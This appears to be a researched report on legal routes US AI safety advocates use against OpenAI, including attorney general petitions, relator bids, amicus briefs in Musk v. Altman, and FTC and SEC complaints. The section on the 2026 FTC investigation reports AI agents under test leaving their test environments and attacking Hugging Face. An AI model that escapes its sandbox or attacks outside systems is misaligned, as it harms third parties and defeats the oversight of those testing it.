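# Legal complaints, amicus briefs and appeals to state attorneys general as AI safety advocacy

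## What advocates can ask of courts and attorneys general

Since 2023, AI safety groups, former employees of AI companies and allied civic organisations in the United States have asked courts, federal agencies and state attorneys general to restrain AI developers. Their usual target is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states have powers over charities that they lack over ordinary companies. An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, who enforces its consumer and safety laws and supervises charities on the public's behalf. The two who matter most here are Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

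AI safety advocates rarely sue in their own name. They write letters, file complaints, ask permission to sue on the state's behalf, or submit arguments in other people's lawsuits. All of these leave the decision to someone else, which advocates settle for mainly because they lack standing to sue.

### Standing, and who speaks for a charity's beneficiaries

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a dispute over a charity, the California Supreme Court tied standing to a specific party's interest in the outcome of the lawsuit (Guerrero, 2023). A group that fears what a future AI model might do has trouble showing such an interest. Federal courts require an injury to the plaintiff that has already happened or is imminent, and a catastrophe that may be years away and would affect everyone alike is hard to fit into that test. Someone a chatbot has already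 harmed can sue, but a group that wants to prevent such harm usually can't.

Private lawyers in California could once sue under the state's consumer law, the Unfair Competition Law, without a client who had been harmed. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, as the California Attorney General (2022) recounted in a brief in the *Turner* case. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property.

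Charity law restricts who may sue even further. A charity holds its assets in charitable trust, meaning it has a legal duty to use them only for the charitable purpose donors gave them for. FindLaw reproduces California's list of those who may sue over a breach: the corporation (or a member in its name), its officers, its directors, people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone to whom the attorney general gives permission. The list does not include the people the charity exists to benefit.

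A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who breaches the trust. A charity's beneficiaries are a large group with no fixed membership. If each of them could sue, the charity might face constant lawsuits, and if none could, nobody would hold its directors to its purpose. The law therefore gives the job of enforcing that purpose to one public official, the attorney general. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the beneficiaries whom Jennings represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity", though only Delaware's voters elect her.

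The obvious weakness of relying on attorneys general is their limited capacity. In a 2022 brief, California's attorney general said he supervised well over 100,000 charitable organisations, and that registered charities had reported assets of more than $854 billion. He said his office could not reasonably investigate every allegation by itself and often would not know that anything was wrong, so he wanted insiders to keep their right to sue. The plaintiff, Debra Turner, had sued four fellow directors of a foundation, who then left her off the board at the next election. The lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a director who sues while in office may continue the case after losing the seat. The ruling does not help outsiders, because the plaintiff must still be a director on the day she files.

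### OpenAI's structure and its two supervisors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to Bonta and Jennings. In 2019, short of money for computing power, its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a request to Bonta from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, puts the cap for the first round at 100 times the money invested. The subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), ranked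 the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The mission changed slightly between 2015 and 2020. The 2015 certificate spoke of funding AI research for the public's benefit, and a 2020 amendment introduced the wording about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefiting all of humanity. This corporate structure was still in place in 2024.

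People dispute how much control the board really had. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Staff and Microsoft, the main investor, threatened consequences, Altman returned within days, and the directors who had opposed him resigned. The petitioners took this as proof that the nonprofit could no longer protect its own assets. Hedley and colleagues, who had their own list of safety promises that OpenAI had broken, argued against dismissing the structure as worthless. In their view, when people ignore an enforceable duty, the remedy is to enforce it. If one of the departing directors had sued before resigning, they could have cited the *Turner* ruling, issued three months earlier, to argue that the case should continue after they left, at least if California's rule applies to a Delaware corporation. After the resignations, enforcement depended largely on the two attorneys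 general.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have separate claims to jurisdiction over OpenAI. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs how a corporation runs itself, including what its directors owe and to whom. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that the attorney general bears the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries. California's claim rests on OpenAI's presence in the state. Government Code section 12598 gives California's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts there, and the surrounding statute covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. OpenAI registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's charity registry the following year.

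The petitioners went further and argued that California had the stronger connection to OpenAI's charitable assets, since OpenAI had built them up there and had little contact with Delaware. In a reply to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) listed the choice between Delaware and California law among the arguments it did not answer in detail. By then it was talking to both states' attorneys general about the restructuring, its plan to turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests). So OpenAI dealt with two supervisors, however a court might have ruled on jurisdiction, and either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

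Frazier thinks this is a poor way to settle the matter. He argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, and that letting two of them decide how a leading AI laboratory is structured invites inconsistent enforcement. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for such companies. His worry about resources is consistent with what California's attorney general told the court in 2022, but an office can hire outside help for a case it cares about. Jennings, for example, retained outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine OpenAI's plan. Advocates therefore need to make their case one of the few that an office cares about.

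### The four routes

Anyone may write to an attorney general. Drafting a letter or petition can take considerable time (the April 2025 petition runs to 29 pages of corporate history and case law), and the attorney general doesn't have to investigate or even reply. But a letter can lead to serious action. California's attorney general can compel people to testify under oath and hand over documents. He can sue, ask a court to stop a transaction, and recover his legal costs from the defendants. He can also use the threat of these actions to negotiate.

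It is hard to know whether a letter to an attorney general had any effect. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to Bonta at least twice to urge an investigation of OpenAI's nonprofit status, the second time with evidence from a lawsuit by Musk, as it explained in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Jennings's office says that she opened her review on 9 October 2024 in reaction to news of OpenAI's plans, and it doesn't credit any petition. The letters may still have had an effect, but officials have little reason to say publicly who prompted them, so advocates can seldom point to a document that shows their influence.

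An advocate who wants to run the case can ask to become a relator, a private person whom an attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. This is the only route that would give an advocacy group the standing it otherwise lacks, and it is the most demanding. In California any person may apply. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 1*, the applicant serves the papers on the proposed defendant and files them with the attorney general within five days. The papers include a complaint, a statement of facts and legal argument, and *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 2* also requires a notice inviting the defendant to explain why the attorney general should refuse. The applicant must therefore pay for most of the preparation of a lawsuit and show it to the other side before knowing whether the suit may go ahead. The attorney general has to consider the application, which his office calls a time-intensive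 process, but may refuse it.

Musk, who had fallen out with Altman and now runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) named California Attorney General Bonta as a defendant because one of the claims could not proceed without the attorney general and Bonta had not agreed to join as a plaintiff. Musk and a co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, also applied for relator status, which Bonta's office refused in April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office wrote in its refusal letter that a relator generally has no personal stake in the relief, whereas Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for himself. Two months earlier, a consortium he led had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI, as The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025)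 notes. A failed application can also help the defendant, since OpenAI's lawyers told the federal judge about the refusal within a day, in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). When Musk's side asked again, the office answered that it had no statutory basis for reconsidering, MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports.

A nonprofit with nothing to gain would avoid the objection about personal stake, but it would still have to persuade the attorney general's office that its suit served the public. If it failed, it would have no fallback, because advocacy groups don't sit on OpenAI's board. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California let the plaintiffs proceed because they sat on the college's board, even though the attorney general had also refused them relator status after concluding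 that the changes at the college would not harm the public.

An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case, so it requires a lawsuit that somebody else has already brought. Anyone may offer one. Encode, an AI policy group, offered one in Musk's case by filing a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) on 27 December 2024. The expense is lawyers' time. The judge may refuse the brief, or accept it and never mention it. Its author cannot add claims, demand documents or appeal, and if the parties settle, the court never rules on its argument. At best the judge adopts the reasoning, and the ruling then binds the defendant as any other would. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the brief affected the ruling. California's attorney general was an amicus in *Turner*, and a year later the court reached the result he had urged, but Turner's own lawyers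 had argued for the same result.

Lastly, anyone may file a regulatory complaint, which asks an agency or an attorney general to investigate a suspected breach of a particular law. Filing one with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, is free, though assembling the evidence takes work. The agency usually doesn't have to act, and it tends to investigate in private, so the complainant may not learn for a long time whether it has acted. If it does act, the result can be a binding order or a financial penalty. Unlike a letter about a charity's purpose, a complaint needs a rule that the developer may have broken. For years that mostly meant general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since January 2026, California has also had SB 53, a safety law specific to frontier AI developers.

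### The groups

Three of the organisations in these cases exist because of AI. Encode, which began as a youth movement, lobbies for AI safety legislation. The Midas Project is a watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their public safety commitments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology does the legal work. The circle is small. Tyler Whitmer, who represents Legal Advocates, signed Encode's motion as outside counsel in December 2024 and four months later signed *Not for Private Gain* under the new organisation's name.

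Not For Private Gain is the name of both the open letter and the coalition behind it. The first signatory is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. The others include nine more former OpenAI staff, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, several law professors and two Nobel laureates in economics. Some signatories, such as a Catholic social justice lobby, come from well outside the field, but the letter's argument is about AI safety.

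Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, works on AI among many other subjects. EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of Californian nonprofit, labour and philanthropic bodies. One member is Economic Security California, an arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on economic policy and has pressed Bonta over what it calls OpenAI's disregard for its nonprofit status.

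The groups' different backgrounds affect what they ask for. The April 2025 petition came from the same civic and philanthropic world as EyesOnOpenAI. It asked for OpenAI to be treated like the nonprofit health providers that became commercial in the 1990s, which Californian regulators required to pay the full value of their charitable assets into independent foundations. Hedley and colleagues argued that no price could make up for losing control of a company that was trying to build AGI. An attorney general who secured a fair valuation for an independent foundation without blocking the restructuring would have met much of the petitioners' demand but almost none of the safety groups'.

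## Complaints to federal agencies

One early complaint to a federal agency relied on consumer law, and another relied on securities law. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research nonprofit in Washington, told the FTC that OpenAI was breaking consumer-protection law by selling GPT-4. In the summer of 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting to the agency. News of an FTC inquiry into OpenAI came within four months of CAIDP's complaint, and in 2026 the FTC confirmed an inquiry into the whole industry. The evidence that advocates prompted the first inquiry is weak, and there is none so far that they prompted the second.

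### The complaint about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. CAIDP announced on 20 March that it would file a complaint with the FTC, and on 30 March it submitted the 46-page *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023). Marc Rotenberg, who signed the complaint as CAIDP's general counsel, had also signed that month's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and CAIDP reproduced the letter's first 25 names for the FTC.

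CAIDP based its complaint on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A company can also deceive by making claims without a reasonable basis. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If the FTC has reason to believe a company has broken Section 5, it can bring a case in its own administrative process or in court.

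Much of CAIDP's evidence came from the technical report and system card that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. (A system card describes a model's risks and the safeguards against them.) In these documents, OpenAI warned of disinformation, weapons proliferation and cyberattacks, found that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, and conceded that its safeguards were limited and brittle. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 knowing about these problems and without any independent assessment, and had then tried to pass responsibility to its customers through a usage policy.

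The dangers OpenAI had published support a charge of unfairness better than one of deception, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding what it has published. CAIDP could also quote FTC guidance, issued ten days before the complaint, that merely warning customers about misuse would hardly deter bad actors. But unfairness requires actual or likely injury, and GPT-4 was two weeks old, so CAIDP had to argue largely from harms that OpenAI had predicted. Predicted harms can count because the legal standard includes practices "likely to cause" injury, but the FTC would still have had to prove that the harms were likely and weigh them against the benefits to millions of users.

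CAIDP also cited the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had endorsed, and the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI. The guidelines include a duty to shut down any system that humans can no longer control, which is close to what AI safety groups want from developers. CAIDP called both sets of principles "established public policies", a category that the FTC may consider when it judges unfairness. The statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, forbids the FTC from making such policies the primary basis of its decision, so the principles could support a finding of injury but not replace one.

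CAIDP wanted the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find a violation and halt further commercial releases of GPT models. It also asked for independent assessments before each release and throughout a model's life, a public system for reporting incidents, and baseline rules for all generative AI products. The FTC had imposed drastic remedies before. In settlements in 2021 and 2022, it made a photo app and a company that had collected children's data destroy the algorithms they had built from users' data, because of how they had handled that data. CAIDP, however, was asking the FTC to stop a product because of what the product might do. This is closer to how regulators treat new medicines, and Congress has never given the FTC that kind of licensing power over software.

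### Whether the complaint led to the 2023 inquiry

On 18 May 2023 Christabel Randolph, a CAIDP fellow, asked the FTC's commissioners at a public meeting whether they had opened an investigation, and told them that CAIDP had not even received an acknowledgement. On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement about the investigations of ChatGPT that regulators had begun in Italy, Canada, France and elsewhere, and repeated that the FTC had not acknowledged the first filing. Later that month *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

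On its case page, *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), CAIDP announced the FTC's investigation of OpenAI as the one it had requested. Its main argument is that the FTC's demand letter to OpenAI matches its complaint, since both cover bias, transparency, privacy, safety and deception.

The documents do match, but they probably would have matched even if FTC staff had never read CAIDP's complaint, because both the complaint and the staff would have drawn on guidance that the FTC had been publishing since 2016. In that guidance, the agency told companies to avoid biased results, be open about how they use data and not exaggerate what their products can do. A match on something peculiar to CAIDP, such as a question about the Universal Guidelines, would be stronger evidence that the complaint influenced the FTC, but CAIDP's own comparison of the documents lists none.

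The dates also don't show whether the complaint led to the FTC's investigation. The July supplement almost certainly came too late to matter, since the FTC had to draft a detailed demand letter before newspapers could report on it. The March complaint came early enough, but so did Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, imposed a day later, and a senator's letter to OpenAI and other companies about child safety. FTC staff were already watching the industry before the complaint, having issued warnings about AI marketing in February and about chatbots and deepfakes on 20 March.

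The FTC's record with similar complaints is another reason to doubt that CAIDP's complaint prompted the agency to act. In April 2023 CAIDP wrote that the FTC had failed to act on several pending complaints about AI products. If complaints alone usually fail to prompt action, something else probably did so this time, and the obvious candidate is the sudden prominence of ChatGPT. The complaint may still have helped by giving staff a legal theory and a set of quotations, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it did. The lack of an acknowledgement is only weak evidence that the complaint had no effect, because the FTC mostly investigates in private.

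On 14 November 2023, CAIDP completed a 37-page second supplement to its complaint, urging the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards. CAIDP's account of the case ends with that filing and lists no finding or order. OpenAI meanwhile kept releasing models. In September 2026 it chose on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

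### The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC

The second complaint concerned OpenAI's agreements with its employees. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), an attorney for the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements did this by prohibiting employees from communicating with the SEC about securities violations and by making them give up any right to a whistleblower award. The award is a share of the money the SEC collects when a person's information leads to a large penalty. Someone who reports an employer may never work in the industry again, so a waiver can discourage reporting even where the contract allows it.

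The formal complaint has stayed confidential, but the public knows of it through a letter dated 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. *The Washington Post* first reported on the letter, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, shared a copy with the Associated Press.

This legal argument was much simpler than CAIDP's. The whistleblowers gave the SEC the agreements, and its staff could compare the wording with the rule without having to predict what a model would do or weigh its benefits. The lawyers could also cite earlier cases in which the SEC had enforced the same rule.

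The complaint was simple, but its subject was narrow. In a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, said that the contracts kept employees from raising concerns about AI safety with federal regulators. That may be true, but the SEC's rule protects only reports about securities violations. The rule would protect an engineer who believed that a new model was dangerous if, for example, OpenAI had misled investors about the danger. If OpenAI had been candid with investors and released the model anyway, there might be no securities violation to report. A complete victory at the SEC would therefore have removed one obstacle to speaking out, but it would not have given safety staff a general right to warn the government.

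OpenAI told the press that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) from its departure process. Embarrassing press coverage explains the first changes better than the complaint does, because journalists had exposed the exit agreements in May 2024, before the whistleblowers sent their letter to Gensler. The letter itself asked the SEC to review the changes OpenAI already seemed to be making. A pending complaint would have given OpenAI a reason to make those changes thorough, but that is conjecture. The SEC is not publicly known to have taken any action over the agreements.

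One official, Senator Grassley, did act on the whistleblowers' complaint. In a letter to Altman on 1 August 2024, he cited the complaint and the whistleblowers' letter to Gensler, and said he was concerned that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). CAIDP has no comparable document from the FTC. But Grassley was already receptive to such a complaint, since by his own account he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. His letter requested answers but did not bind or punish the company.

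### Complaints about tax status

Advocates who believe that OpenAI has misused its charitable status can also complain to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which oversees the tax exemption of charities and accepts complaints about exempt organisations from anyone. The effect of a complaint is even harder to trace there than at the FTC, because federal law makes taxpayers' information confidential and the IRS generally cannot tell complainants what it did.

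The claim that OpenAI's nonprofit is now a private foundation looks like a weak ground for such a complaint. Some commentators suggested after the restructuring of October 2025 that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had become one. Private foundations face stricter federal rules than public charities, including limits on dealings with insiders and on how much of a business they may own. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity. She also has concerns about some of the rules that apply to both kinds of organisation, but Congress or the Treasury would have to change those, and a complaint about one charity would not do so.

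### The FTC's investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the investigation covered the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse safety incidents. The FTC is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and civil penalties are possible. CAIDP chose the same legal ground in 2023.

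On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The request for marketing material suggests that staff want to compare what the companies promised with what happened, which would be a deception case, though the FTC hasn't said so. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned prospective investors, in the papers for its stock-market listing, that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Infobae reported that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November.

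No published account links the investigation to an advocate's complaint. Reuters traced the investigation to a series of incidents reported since July, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, discussing this kind of incident in September, told Reuters that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own.

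The best-known actions by advocates that summer are also unlikely to have caused the FTC's investigation. At the end of July dozens of organisations, including Public Citizen, called for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but they addressed their letter to Congress, as FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported. Like Ferguson later, they held OpenAI responsible, arguing that the break-in resulted from its choices about the agents' objectives and the design of the test. FTC staff may well have read the letter, since it was public and the press covered it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident on 29 September, one day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, but the FTC had opened that investigation weeks earlier, in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic,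 OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

The exact starting date of the FTC's inquiry is uncertain, so there is a small possibility that something other than the companies' own disclosures prompted it. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, put the start before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters's account, unless the FTC began with something smaller and widened its inquiry as the disclosures came in. If it did, a confidential complaint could have prompted the first step, and outsiders might not learn of it for years. So far, there is evidence only for the disclosures as the cause.

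Those disclosures also gave the FTC evidence of actual attacks. In 2023 CAIDP could only quote OpenAI's prediction that GPT-4 might make cyberattacks easier, but by the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had left test environments and carried out attacks. Before it can use Section 5 against the companies, the FTC must still connect those attacks to consumer injury or to a promise the companies broke.

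## Amicus briefs in Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit should make it easier than an agency investigation to see whether outside groups affected a decision, because judges have to publish their reasons and agencies investigate in private. In Elon Musk's federal suit against OpenAI, formally called *Musk v. Altman*, Encode filed an amicus brief in December 2024, and twelve former OpenAI employees offered another in April 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief but did not cite it when she denied the injunction Encode wanted. She refused to accept the employees' brief. In May 2026 she dismissed Musk's claims because he had brought them too late.

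### Musk's claim that OpenAI held his money in trust

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew the suit that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and sued again in federal court two months later. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, counted 26 legal theories in the new suit, including racketeering, fraud and breaches of antitrust law. Breach of charitable trust was the one that mattered to AI safety groups.

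A donor can create a charitable trust by giving money on terms that restrict it to a charitable purpose. Musk gave OpenAI more than $44 million in its early years, and he claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken it on the promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had indicated the entire case would depend on whether his donations had created such a trust.

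Musk had no contract or gift agreement as evidence, only emails and some much later social media posts. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit, and Musk replied "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk refused to give more money until the others committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI's lawyers countered with evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. A formal grant agreement would not necessarily have helped Musk's case, because such agreements often state that there are no promises outside the document.

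An attorney general would not have needed the emails, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to a charitable purpose regardless of what its founders told a particular donor, and an attorney general can enforce that commitment directly. Musk hoped to use this power as a relator, but California turned him down in April 2025. The Star reported that the attorney general's office objected to his personal stake and did not see how his action served the state's public interest. Bonta also asked to be dropped as a defendant, according to a list of the filings published by Law360.

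Bonta's office was discussing the restructuring with OpenAI when California refused, and the refusal did not mean that the state endorsed the plan. The office probably saw little benefit in sharing control of the matter with the owner of a rival company. The refusal left Musk to sue as a donor, with only the emails to prove the terms of his donations.

### What a preliminary injunction requires

Gonzalez Rogers thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI could have finished restructuring by then. In late November 2024 Musk therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until the trial. He wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit enterprise, sharing directors and sensitive information with Microsoft, doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest, and discouraging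 its investors from funding rivals.

The judge set out the legal test in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a plaintiff must show that:

- he is likely to win at trial;
- he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
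- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours him;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also lets judges use a sliding scale. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if he would suffer far more without it than the defendant would with it. He must also show that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm and that the injunction is in the public interest.

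Outsiders usually have little to add on the first three requirements, because the parties know the facts of their own dispute best. They can add more on the public interest, which the judge had to consider even though neither Musk nor OpenAI could claim to speak for the public. Encode wrote its brief for that part of the test.

### Encode's argument

OpenAI announced on 26 December 2024 that it planned to move control of its operations to a public benefit corporation. Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) the next day. The motion supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring and took no side on his other three requests. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

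Encode first argued that the public has an interest in AI safety. It quoted the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Altman had signed. It added that the judge did not have to believe in extinction risk to agree, since people already faced disinformation, algorithmic bias and job losses from AI. It also cited a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. In another poll it cited, 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

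Encode relied on corporate law to argue that the public is safer with a nonprofit in charge of OpenAI, since those polls show only that people are worried about AI. Under the *Oberly v. Kirby* ruling, the directors of a Delaware charity have a special duty to advance its purpose, and OpenAI had repeatedly described its purpose as safe AI that benefits humanity. Directors of a Delaware PBC must instead balance the public benefit against the financial interests of stockholders. Under Delaware's statute, the stated public benefit does not give them a duty to the people who might gain from it. Encode concluded that the restructuring would turn an organisation with a legal obligation to pursue safety into one that could trade safety off against profit.

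Encode gave two examples of what the public would lose. The first was a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Encode asked how a company that must seek a return for investors could legally do that. The second was the board's power to cancel equity. Altman wrote in an October 2022 text message that the capped-profit structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", which Encode said would be impossible after the restructuring.

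The second example is stronger because it concerns a specific power that the nonprofit would give up. Encode probably overstated the difference on the charter. PBC directors have wide discretion in striking the balance, so they could choose to help a rival for safety's sake, though they would not be obliged to. The old obligation was also hard to enforce, as the board found when it tried to remove Altman in 2023.

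Encode's last argument was that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode quoted OpenAI's advice to investors to think of their money as something like a donation, since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. If OpenAI was right, a large payment could hardly make up for the nonprofit's loss of control.

Two days after the filing, Encode (2024) issued a press release with supportive statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell said the nonprofit was giving up its ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. The endorsements helped with the press but were not evidence before the court.

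### Delaware's filing

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings asked to file a brief on 30 December 2024, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed it. Jennings took no position on the injunction. Piedmont Exedra reported that she told the judge that Delaware law governed the restructuring, that she was already reviewing it and talking to OpenAI, and that she could ask for changes or seek an injunction in Delaware's courts. She would look at whether OpenAI's assets would still serve their charitable purpose and whether its directors were meeting their duties.

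Jennings and Encode agreed that the restructuring could harm the public, but their briefs may have had opposite effects on the judge. Encode wanted her to act at once. Jennings gave her reason to think that a public official would act if necessary, which made refusing Musk less risky. Musk's lawyers replied that Delaware's interest was welcome but late, and that the state could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

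Unlike Encode, Jennings could also carry out what she described. Her review continued after the judge denied the injunction and ended on 28 October 2025, when the Delaware Department of Justice issued a Statement of No Objection to a revised restructuring.

In January 2025 the Justice Department also filed a statement of interest on behalf of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission. The department took no position on the facts, but its reading of antitrust law seemed close to Musk's. The judge nevertheless found Musk's own case insufficient and rejected both of his antitrust requests.

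### Why the injunction failed

The judge heard the motion on 4 February 2025. She indicated that she would probably deny it and complained that Musk's filings were vague and broad, but added that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). On 4 March she denied all four requests.

Three of them failed for reasons unrelated to charitable trusts. Musk's AI company, xAI, had offered little beyond news articles as evidence of the alleged pressure on investors. The two people who linked OpenAI's board to Microsoft had left before Musk complained about them. Neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, belonged to any group that California law allows to sue over self-dealing.

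Musk came closer to winning a preliminary injunction with his claim about the restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of a promise, and she called the emails "highly suggestive". But nobody had written down any terms, and Musk himself seemed to have considered a for-profit OpenAI. She called his chance of winning at trial "a toss-up" and found that this was not enough for an injunction.

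The judge's comments on the other requirements were much more favourable to Musk, but they all depended on a trust existing. If one did, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, the balance of hardships would favour Musk, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would do irreparable harm. The sliding scale lets a strong case on the public interest offset a weak one on the merits, but it did not help Musk because his public interest case was subject to the same doubt about whether a trust existed.

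This was a problem for Encode, whose argument did not depend on Musk's emails. If a profit-seeking OpenAI would endanger the public, it would do so whether or not Musk had attached conditions to his gift. Gonzalez Rogers neither accepted nor rejected that argument. She treated the public interest as an interest in enforcing a trust, if one existed. That is narrower than Encode wanted but reasonable for a trial judge, since a court needs a legal wrong before it can stop a company from doing something dangerous.

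The judge's account of the public interest had little to do with safety. She quoted OpenAI's founding documents, under which the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain, its technology would benefit the public, and it would share that technology openly where applicable. She attributed to the plaintiffs the argument that a for-profit structure might endanger these aims. She cited neither Encode nor Delaware, and her account does not include the substance of Encode's argument, which she could have used without citing it.

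Musk's motion failed because of doubt about the facts. In a footnote, the judge found his standing as a donor sufficient for the purposes of the motion. Some commentators on AI safety nevertheless read the ruling as a near-victory, believing that only Musk's doubtful standing had saved OpenAI and that an attorney general, whose standing nobody disputes, would probably have won. They were partly right about attorneys general, who would not have needed Musk's emails, but the judge had not ruled on whether the restructuring broke charity law.

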